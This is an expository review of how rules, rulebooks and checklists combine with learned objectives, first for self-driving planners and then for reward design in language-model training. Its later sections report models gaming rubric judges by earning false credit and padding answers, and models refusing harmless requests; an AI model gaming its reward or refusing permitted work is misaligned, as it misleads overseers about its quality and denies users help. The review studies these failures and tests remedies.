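Hydra-MDP, which learned from both human driving logs and traffic-rule scores, completed 29.8% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 16.4% for UniAD, which learned by imitation. This agrees with the NAVSIM results, though the planners differ in more than their use of rules. The study tested only eight planners, and closed-loop scores vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, so it is better evidence for the benchmark as a whole than for the value of any single rule.

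### Adding rules to an existing planner

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Learning to Explain While Planning*. They took a diffusion planner that had learned from human drivers and trained it further with six rules covering collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, the car's physical limits, comfort and progress. This planner changes its path directly to reduce violations, whereas Hydra-MDP++ learns to predict the rules' results.

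The collision rule asks for a gap that grows with the speed at which two vehicles approach each other:

safe gap = 0.5 m + 0.8 s × closing speed + closing speed² / (8 m/s²)

At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the safe gap is 0.5 + 3.2 + 2 = 5.7 m. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the shortfall, so a 4.7 m gap receives about four times the penalty of a 5.2 m gap. The researchers divide each rule's penalty by its typical size to combine rules measured in different units, then add the weighted total to the imitation loss.

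They tested the planner in closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic. Higher is better on every measure:

| Test set | Total, before → after | Collision, before → after | Progress, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (val14) | 82.70 → 81.37 | 92.98 → 94.01 | 96.60 → 94.90 |
| Random | 82.82 → 84.48 | 94.06 → 96.36 | 97.70 → 96.93 |
| Hard | 68.94 → 70.62 | 86.95 → 92.10 | 92.65 → 90.07 |

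The rules reduced collisions on every set, especially the hard one, but slightly slowed the car's progress. On the standard set, the lost progress outweighed the gain in safety. Further training without rules raised the total on the hard set to 69.20, so the rules account for about 1.4 points of the 1.7-point gain. This is the best evidence here that rules can improve an imitation planner in difficult situations, because little else differs in the comparison. But the overall gain is small, and the test score measures much the same things as the rules.

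The effect of the collision rule depended on how it was added. When the researchers used it to steer the original planner at run time, the total score on the hard set fell to 59.92 and the collision score fell from 86.95 to 76.65. Steering had worked well for the robot arm that kept a can upright, but in traffic it made collisions more common. The comfort score also fell sharply, which suggests that the corrections produced abrupt movements.

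The planner also estimates how strongly each rule would change its current path, which could help an engineer find where the rules and the learned behaviour disagree. On the standard set, these estimates correlated weakly with the danger that followed, at 0.16 for collisions and 0.23 for lane boundaries.

Ye and colleagues name fixed rule weights as a limitation. The planner cannot give lane boundaries less weight when a parked truck blocks the lane.

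## Ranked traffic rules compared with people's judgements of driving

With fixed weights, enough progress or comfort can outweigh almost any rule. An alternative is to rank the rules so that no gain on a lower rule makes up for a loss on a higher one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced the rulebook, a format for such rankings, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used it for nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

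Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores a trajectory, giving 0 if the trajectory complies and a higher number the more severe the breach. The design assumes that a car will sometimes have to break a rule. If a speed rule returned 1 for any speeding, slowing down would not improve the score of a car already over the limit, so Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still improves the score when a car can no longer avoid an impact.

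Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules form a single ranked list, the better trajectory is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule on which the two differ.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist and has two ways to pass:

| Rule, most important first | A: pass within the lane | B: cross the lane line |
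|---|---|---|
| Avoid collision (energy transferred) | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 1.5 m from the cyclist (metres short) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Stay in lane (seconds over the line) | 0 | 4 |

The trajectories tie on collision and B does better on clearance, so B wins. Its four seconds over the line don't matter.

A weighted sum can rank A and B differently from the rulebook. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, A has a total penalty of 3 and B has 4, so A ranks first. Raising the clearance weight from 10 to 20 increases A's penalty to 6 and puts B first, but A ranks first again if B spends seven seconds over the line. The rulebook would rank B first even if A were only one centimetre too close and B spent a minute in the wrong lane.

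A car that waited behind the cyclist would break none of the three rules, so it would rank above both trajectories. The rulebook therefore needs a rule about making progress. That rule must rank above the one about staying in lane, because otherwise progress could never justify crossing the line.

If the rulebook does not rank clearance against staying in lane, neither A nor B ranks above the other, because each is worse on one of these rules and not better on any higher rule. The planner may choose either, though both still rank above a trajectory that hits the cyclist. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful because a national rulebook can leave a question open for a region or a manufacturer to settle later by adding a priority. They prove that such additions never reverse a preference the rulebook already fixes.

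The designer can also give two rules equal rank and merge them into one, for example as a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes ordinary weighted scoring as a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank. Equal rank alone would not determine the choice between A and B, because the designer would still have to choose the weights.

### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether a rulebook agrees with people's judgements of driving. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios with 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five experienced drivers from an online work platform watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. The drivers made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

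Experts who had not seen these data wrote 14 rules and ranked them, putting avoidance of collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first. They left a few rules unranked against each other, such as clearance from vehicles on the left and on the right, so the rulebook gave no preference for 118 of the pairs. A small decision tree trained on people's choices provided the preference for those pairs.

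The researchers also trained several models to predict the crowd's choice from the same 14 violation scores. Logistic regression learns one weight per rule, so it is a form of weighted sum. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Agreement with the crowd's choice | All pairs | Pairs on which over 90% of people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% |
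| Rulebook, with a tree for undecided pairs | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% |

Overall, the experts' ranking did about as well as the fitted weighted sum, given that these figures vary by two to three points between test sets. The median annotator agreed with the crowd on 84.1% of pairs. But differences of opinion explain only some of the rulebook's errors, because about a quarter of those errors were on pairs where more than 90% of people agreed.

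Overall accuracy can also hide a serious mistake. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The crowd preferred hitting the vehicle by 29 votes to 5, and the rulebook ranked the two outcomes the same way. The random forest and logistic regression ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. The five dissenting votes may be partly due to the videos, which did not always show clearly whether the car had hit anything.

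People and the rulebook disagreed for several reasons:

- A threshold was too strict. The rulebook favoured a car that changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian who was off the road. All 14 annotators preferred the car that passed closer.
- A rule gave too little weight to speed. Of 34 annotators, 33 preferred a slow, close pass of a pedestrian on the road to a much faster pass at a greater distance.
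- A rule was missing. Nothing required the car to give way at a pedestrian crossing.
- The ranking was too rigid. All 14 annotators preferred moving slightly onto the wrong side of the road to passing very close to a vehicle on the right, but the rule about the correct side ranked higher.

Better rules would fix the problems with the threshold, the speed and the crossing. The wrong-side case comes from strict ranking itself, under which even a tiny breach of a higher rule outweighs a large breach of a lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of the higher rule that are smaller than a threshold learned from data.

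The results cover only a small part of ordinary driving, because the scenarios had sunny weather and no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the other road users did not react to the car.

### Learning the rules from recorded driving

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns the rules themselves from recordings of human drivers. It starts with 63 statements about the traffic situation and 20 about the car's planned path. Training adjusts the thresholds in these statements and connects the statements with "always", "eventually", "and", "or" and "not", so that the recorded drives score as highly as possible.

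Almost all the recorded driving is acceptable, so the easiest way to give the recordings high scores is to learn a rule that every drive satisfies, such as "the car is in its lane or it is not". Without a step to prevent this, every learned rule was of this kind. Xiong and colleagues therefore tighten the thresholds throughout training and favour "and" over "or". In a test on car-following, their chosen settings produced no such rules in ten runs.

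The researchers then used the learned rules to choose among 15 proposed paths in a closed-loop simulation. The planner scored 0.93 in traffic that reacted to the car, compared with 0.91 using rules written by experts and 0.81 using a neural network to evaluate the paths. The gain over the experts' rules is small, but the method needed much less manual tuning.

Two of the learned rules contain exceptions:

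- If the car always has a safe time to collision, it always drives comfortably.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it overtakes at some point.

The comfort rule sensibly allows hard braking in an emergency. The speed rule is harder to defend because it exempts cars that overtake, and in most places the limit applies to them too. The exemption has no maximum speed and covers a car's whole planned path if it overtakes someone along the way. In scenarios where overtaking was rare, the method sometimes learned a plain speed limit instead. The exemption therefore reflects what drivers in the recordings did, which nobody had judged to be right or wrong.

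### Adjusting the ranking to people's choices

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) reused the Reasonable Crowd data to test a new rulebook that ranks groups of rules. The rulebook matched the crowd's judgements on 80.9% of pairs without fitting, and on 81.8% after they tuned its thresholds. Choosing a separate ranking for each scenario, with the safety-critical group always on top, raised agreement to 86.0%.

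The last figure probably overstates the benefit, because Chang and colleagues appear to have chosen and scored the rankings on the same pairs. The four movable groups allow 24 rankings, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs. Even with the best ranking for every scenario, 14% of the crowd's choices remained unexplained. The cause must be something other than the order of the groups, such as how the rules measure violations or how strict the ranking is.

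In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The original rulebook favoured swerving to keep clear of them, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. The tuned ranking matched them by placing predictable driving above clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest that people cared about who had caused the car and pedestrians to be so close. If so, the new ranking matches people's judgement in this scenario but ignores the reason for it, and it could also allow a car to drive too close to pedestrians who were standing still. It would be better to separate violations caused by the car from those caused by others, as Censi and colleagues did for collisions.

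Agreement with people is a poor test of whether a rulebook's choices depend on the right rules. When Chang and colleagues changed how the clearance rules classify a vehicle as in front or to the side, only 23 of the rulebook's choices changed, but a different rule decided the outcome in 251 cases. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), a ranking of three criteria matched 84.9% of 146 votes, compared with 72.9% for the best single criterion. The top two criteria never favoured different trajectories, so the votes could not show which should come first.

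Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, looked for cases where NAVSIM's version 2 score was likely to be wrong. Its lane-keeping check fails a car that stays more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if the car is passing a stopped vehicle. On 1,166 pairs of trajectories from such cases, the score agreed with a human annotator only 41.4% of the time. That is worse than chance, but they had deliberately chosen difficult pairs, so the figure does not measure agreement in ordinary scenes.

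Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to judge the pairs, and it agreed with the annotator 76.0% of the time. Each pair contained the path a human had driven, and always choosing that path would have matched the annotator 78.2% of the time. The model's input did not identify the human's path, and unlike the human-reference filter, the model can judge scenes that no human has driven. However, the paper's main author made all the test labels. *DriveJudge* (2026) keeps the rule checks as separate programs and uses a vision-language model to select the ones that suit the scene, which makes it easier to see why a path scored badly.

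### When common behaviour is a bad standard

Whether fitting a rule to data improves it depends on why people depart from the rule. The experts had to guess how far a car should stay from a pedestrian who is off the road, and the crowd's choices gave them a reason to revise that distance. Other rules exist because people tend to break them. Suppose the law requires 1.5 m of clearance from cyclists, but drivers usually leave 1.2 m. A threshold that accepts 95% of recorded passes might be 0.9 m. This fitted rule would match the data better but protect cyclists less. It would also flag 5% of those passes however careful or reckless the drivers were, so it would measure how unusual a pass is, not how dangerous.

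*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) instead keeps rules from the UK Highway Code fixed and trains a driving model to follow them. One rule, the hierarchy of road users, gives the most responsibility to those who can do the most harm. The model scored −1 on this rule after imitation alone, and between 0.88 and 1 after training with rewards for following the rules. Leaving individual rules out of the reward made the model break them more often but barely changed its errors in predicting the human's throttle and steering. A model can therefore closely match human driving without learning an important rule.

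People's judgements are a better guide than their behaviour, because drivers may approve of a speed limit they often break. But Helou and colleagues note that speed is hard to judge from a simulated video. Raters can also work from written criteria. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's dataset of difficult driving situations, trained raters scored paths from 0 to 10 and deducted points for specific faults.

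Another safeguard is to let data change only part of a rule. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) start with an STL formula and learn how much each part matters. They multiply the margin for each part by a positive weight before taking the smallest or largest value. If a path has margins of 0.4 and −0.1 on two requirements, no positive weight can make the −0.1 positive. A path that breaks the formula therefore always scores below one that satisfies it, even if every user prefers the unsafe path. In a simulated navigation task, reversing one of five preferences changed the robot's route. They also tested the method on Formula 1 results, but not on road traffic.

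The guarantee covers learned weights but not learned thresholds. Censi and colleagues argue that a car can also learn its clearance thresholds from local driving "without ever compromising safety", because the collision rules still rank higher. But those rules help prevent only the collisions that the planner predicts, even though they rank higher. Clearance protects a cyclist who wobbles unexpectedly, so a threshold learned from careless drivers makes the car more dangerous. A fixed legal minimum would prevent this, and the car could still learn from data to leave more room where people want it.

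Exceptions need a similar limit. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) favoured obeying the law by default and departing from it in limited ways when it conflicts with a more important value. Crossing a lane line to give a cyclist more room meets that standard. Speeding to overtake usually just saves time, so a developer should reject that exception however often it appears in the recordings.

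## Checklists and safety rules alongside preference data in language models

A driving rulebook has to fit every scene, but people's judgements revealed unforeseen cases. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because users can ask them for anything. Developers usually train these models to earn high scores from a reward model. Written criteria can add terms to that score, replace it, or guide a judge that chooses between answers.

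### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Preference data about safety can teach a model the wrong lesson. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to people elsewhere. Fixing such a habit often means collecting or relabelling data. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote the wanted behaviour down instead. Their policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each category of request one of three responses:

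- Hard refusal: a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- Soft refusal: a more tailored reply. For self-harm, it acknowledges the user's emotional state but does not describe methods.
- Comply: a normal answer, for example when a user asks whether a text counts as hate speech.

A language model judges whether each reply fits statements such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". Its probability of answering "yes" is the score for each statement, from 0 to 1. Rules then sort replies into classes. When a request calls for a hard refusal, a polite refusal is ideal, a judgemental one is less good, and a reply that complies is unacceptable. An earlier system, Sparrow, also used rules, but needed people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations.

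The total reward is

total = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where each φ is the probability of a statement or a class, and n is between 18 and 23 depending on the type of response.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. A program then chooses weights that minimise the average of

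max(0, 1 + total for the worse reply − total for the better reply)

over all pairs. The loss for a pair is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Suppose a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives 2.0 to instructions for a burglary and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The loss is 2.5. If the weights add 2 to the refusal and subtract 1 from the instructions, the totals become 2.5 and 1.0, and the loss falls to zero.

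The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, which they used to improve the judge's instructions. But the judge must be a capable model. The largest one they tried classified 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

The method gives the policy priority over the reward model, since the weights must reproduce the policy's ranking whatever scores the reward model gives. But the rules are still terms in a sum, so a new reply with an unusually high helpfulness score could outweigh them.

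### Unsafe replies and needless refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. All three learned from preference data on helpfulness, while one also learned from human safety data and another from the rules. The table shows percentages of replies. For the first two columns, researchers judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. The last column covers replies to 790 real user prompts that a filter had flagged as unsafe, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged these replies.

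| Training | Unsafe | Needless refusals | Unsafe on flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 |
| Human safety data added | 0.0 | 15.3 | 1.2 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The rules more than halved the share of unsafe replies and caused few extra refusals. The human data made the model refuse far more harmless requests but eliminated unsafe replies in the researchers' own evaluation, which had only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal. Mu and colleagues rank the rules first, by 97.1 to 91.7, on a score that counts both kinds of error equally. A developer who considers a dangerous answer much worse than a needless refusal might choose the human data, because the model trained on rules gave about four times as many unsafe replies to flagged prompts as the model trained on human data.

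The human data also contained too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests, so after the first training run the model refused every harmless request in the test. The team corrected the data, but the model remained cautious. A program that generates replies from a written policy can cover each kind of mistake evenly, so the rules' advantage may come partly from better-balanced data.

A further experiment tested the rules and demonstrations separately. The full method also uses the ideal replies as demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Without the rule-based reward, these demonstrations improved safety moderately. A model trained with the reward but not the demonstrations was safe but refused more harmless requests. Removing the reward model's score on safety prompts also slightly increased needless refusals, so the demonstrations, the rule-based reward and the reward model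 all helped.

The test prompts were new but came from the policy's existing categories, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat a kind of harm the policy omits. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, rule-based rewards have been part of OpenAI's safety methods since GPT-4.

### A checklist for each instruction

A fixed policy suits safety, where the same few responses recur, but it can't list what a good translation or a good business plan needs. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, therefore generated a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. They call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback:

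1. Four small language models answer the instruction, which produces answers of varying quality.
2. A much larger model reads them and lists the ways an answer could fail. It writes these as yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The model in training writes two answers to the same instruction.
4. The large model judges each answer on each item, with a score from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times and takes the average.
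5. If code can check an item exactly, such as "contains the letter R at least three times", a program also gives 0 or 100. The item's score is the average of the program's and the judge's.
6. The weighted average over all items decides which answer is better.

For the instruction "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist covers whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). Suppose answer A uses the word and gets 96 from the judge and 100 from the program on the first item, an average of 98. If it gets 80 for grammar, its total is (100 × 98 + 75 × 80) / 175 ≈ 90. Answer B uses "density" instead. The judge misses the substitution and gives 90, but the program gives 0, an average of 45. Even with 95 for grammar, B's total is about 66.

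The researchers keep the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The preference data thus comes from the written criteria, without any person comparing the answers.

Checklists based on sample answers worked better than those the large model wrote from the instruction alone. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the trained model satisfied every constraint 75.3% of the time with checklists based on sample answers and 72.8% with the others.

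### Where the reward model won

Viswanathan and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and changed only the source of the preference pairs. IFEval tests models on requirements that a program can check, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's.

| Source of the pairs | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
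|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Large judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Large judge with checklists | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(The paper prints an IFEval average of 76.0 for Skywork, but the four scores behind it average 76.4.)

The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because the same large model judged the answers in both. Breaking the judgement into specific questions evidently helped, since the model trained with checklists improved on all five tests, while the one trained without them got worse on four and barely changed on Arena-Hard.

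The comparison with the reward model is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Skywork scored clearly higher on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on Arena-Hard, the two tests of general preference, but it made the model worse on IFEval and FollowBench. Most of the harm on IFEval seems to be in formatting. Under strict checking, the share of prompts with every requirement met fell from 72.5% to 68.0%, but when the checker first tidied minor formatting, it rose slightly, from 75.0% to 75.8%.

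Skywork was also better at predicting which answer people prefer. On difficult chat examples it chose correctly 89.9% of the time, against 80.7% for the checklists, and on safety examples 93.0% against 71.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their checklist method is no substitute for safety training. Despite its better predictions, Skywork was not better for training a model to follow exact instructions, perhaps because an answer can please people in general and still ignore one of the user's constraints. On FollowBench questions that restrict the content of the answer, training with Skywork lowered success from 60.0% to 52.8%, while training with checklists raised it to 66.4%.

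Checklists did not always beat demonstrations either. When the researchers trained a version of the model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, it scored 55.8% on FollowBench after imitating recorded chatbot answers and 51.7% after training with checklists, although checklists did better on IFEval. All of these benchmarks use new prompts, but they test the same kind of task as in training, which is answering a written instruction.

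### Adding up the items or judging them together

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used checklist scores directly as the reward for answers to medical and science questions. A language model wrote a checklist for each of about 20,000 questions per field, based on a reference answer. The checklists averaged 7.5 items. The model being trained then wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

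They tried two ways of turning a checklist into a score. Explicit weighting divides the combined weight of the satisfied items by the combined weight of all items. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls, which concern common mistakes, 0.9. With implicit weighting, the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score from 1 to 10.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is dangerous. The table applies the explicit weights to two invented answers. One recommends all 780 milliequivalents and explains the formula, while the other recommends 150 and explains the danger but shows no calculation.

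| Item | Weight | 780 units | 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | no | no |
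| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Share of the total weight | 5.3 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The safe answer scores higher, but the dangerous one still gets a third of the reward. When item scores are summed, correct details partly compensate for a fatal error, as comfort and progress could compensate for unsafe driving. A judge that considers the list as a whole can avoid this, but nobody can then see exactly how it weighed the items. Gunjal and colleagues found that this implicit weighting worked better overall, while explicit weighting was easier to control but brittle. In one test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, removing the importance labels did not lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

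Removing the pitfalls did not change that score. The researchers suggest that a language model has difficulty anticipating likely mistakes. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. The researchers say that pitfalls are phrased positively, so that an answer earns credit for satisfying one, but the published pitfall in the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

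Implicit weighting brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with a judge that gave an overall score without a checklist. Training used open-ended answers, so GPQA-Diamond's answer format was new, but the researchers had chosen training questions to match its subjects.

A separate experiment on HealthBench compares the sources of training more directly:

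| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written checklist, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' checklist | 34.8% |
| Model-written checklist, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation did worst, even though the demonstrations came from experts. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a checklist added another 4.2. These gains hold for new prompts from the same benchmark. HealthBench also scores answers with checklists, so the test favours models that have learned to satisfy them.

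### A checklist that ranks the worse answer first

The model-written checklists in that experiment did as well as the physicians', but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a large gap between model-written and human-written ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Annotators wrote a checklist for each instruction without seeing the answers.

One user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Answer A asks for the missing interest rate. Answer B assumes 3% and calculates a result. People preferred A, but a model-written checklist favoured B:

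| Item | Written by | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that key figures are missing | Human | yes | no |
| Avoids a calculation based on guesses | Human | yes | no |
| Asks the user for the missing figures | Human | yes | no |
| Calculates correctly from its assumptions | Model | no | yes |

Suppose the user means a single deposit with yearly compounding. Over 30 years, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%. The user might also mean yearly deposits or a mortgage. B can satisfy the model's checklist item and still mislead the user by hundreds of thousands. A more careful judge would not correct this, because the problem is what the checklist measures.

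Zhang and colleagues then gave the same judges different checklists and measured how often they chose the answer that people preferred:

| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written checklists than with checklists they generated themselves. Five methods of generating checklists recovered only 26 to 54% of the human items, and most of the items they generated matched no human item. More computation did not help; with GPT-4o-mini, sampling 32 checklists instead of four lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%.

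Judges fail more often on this benchmark than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. This is why some judges without a checklist did worse than chance. The comparison between checklists is still informative, since everything else stayed the same.

The results fit those of Gunjal and colleagues better than they first appear to. The model-written checklists that matched the physicians' drew on reference answers, which already contained expert knowledge. Without reference answers, the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%. Apparently, a language model can turn expert knowledge into a checklist more easily than it can decide by itself what matters.

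Even with human checklists, the judges were wrong on about 15% of pairs at best. In one case, a user needed a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide this but chose it anyway for its better explanation. This defeated the purpose of writing the requirement down, because the judge treated it as one advantage among several.

### How training exploits a checklist

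Training makes these errors more serious because a model learns whatever earns credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the checklist. They trained small models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the results but did not influence training.

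At regular intervals, the researchers took the items that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293, then slipped to 0.277 as training continued. It remained better than the original model, but its training reward did not reflect the decline.

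The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- Partial satisfaction (36%): the item requires two things and the answer supplies one.
- Inferred content (35%): the answer never makes the required statement, but the judge infers it.
- Loose matching (29%): the answer covers the right topic but not the specific claim.

The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but less often. Giving full credit for partly met items could reverse the ranking in the bicarbonate example. The answer that recommends 780 units shows the calculation but not the lower dose, and it describes the acidosis as severe but does not advise caution. If a lenient judge credits both items anyway, that answer's score rises from 0.32 to 0.51, above the safe answer's 0.49.

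A harder problem is that training can make answers worse overall even when the judge applies the checklist correctly. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the checklist. Without it, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

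An answer can therefore satisfy every item and still be worse, because no item covers what is wrong with it. About 90% of the weight in these checklists rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A checklist writer can list ten facts an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant sentence it might add. The share of an answer's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how well it satisfied these items. Longer answers contained more errors mostly because they made more claims.

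The size of the decline is uncertain. When judging without a checklist, the panel had instructions to count false claims and mark down long lists with several errors, which partly built in a preference for short answers. No people compared the two models' answers. The decline was much smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and gave more weight to mistakes. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points, and the panel preferred the original model in 57% of the cases without a tie.

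### Remedies that researchers have tried

A better judge helped most. According to one panel member's ratings, it reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It could not correct the omissions in the checklist.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that would show when to stop training with a weak judge. They put the checklist in the model's prompt, let it write answers, and measured how probable the model found those answers with and without the checklist:

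gap = average log-probability without the checklist − average log-probability with it

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. With a weak judge, the gap stopped closing around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. The method needs no outside judge, but its benefit was modest. In the medical runs with a weak judge, training to the end instead of stopping at the peak would have lowered the panel's score by only 0.45–1.81%. Early stopping also can't detect faults that the checklist omits.

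In the same experiment, scores depended heavily on whether the checklist was in the prompt or used in training. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the checklist. After training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 without the checklist. The comparison is unequal because many checklist items state facts that the answer should contain, and a user asking a new question has no such list.

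Viswanathan and colleagues had already noticed gaming in their early runs, when models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist. It required a direct response in a suitable tone, without irrelevant material. They report no comparison with and without this item, so its effect is unknown. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding more items about mistakes, using different weights and changing the checklists during training, but they did not test these ideas.

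### Training the checklist writer and the judge together

Another approach is to learn from preference data which criteria matter. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained two small language models, one to write a checklist and one to judge pairs of answers with it. Both first imitated examples of checklists and judgements. Training then alternated between two steps:

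1. With the checklists fixed, the judge earns a reward when it chooses the answer that the preference data favour, and a further reward for addressing every item.
2. With the judge fixed, the checklist writer earns a reward when its checklist leads the judge to the favoured answer.

The training order matters because an unreliable judge gives the checklist writer a noisy signal. Across ten test categories, the writer and judge together chose the preferred answer 74.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.4% when the order was reversed. An earlier system that trained the two separately reached 70.1%, and an untrained model in both roles reached 58.9%.

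Xu and colleagues then used the pair to train the same Qwen model that Viswanathan and colleagues used. After one round, the model scored 80.4 on IFEval, 57.8 on Arena-Hard and 47.1 on AlpacaEval. These results beat those from the Skywork reward model on both tests of general preference, without losing accuracy on exact instructions. On InFoBench the model scored 83.7, about the same as the 84.1 for ordinary checklists. The methods also used different training data, so joint training may not account for the whole improvement.

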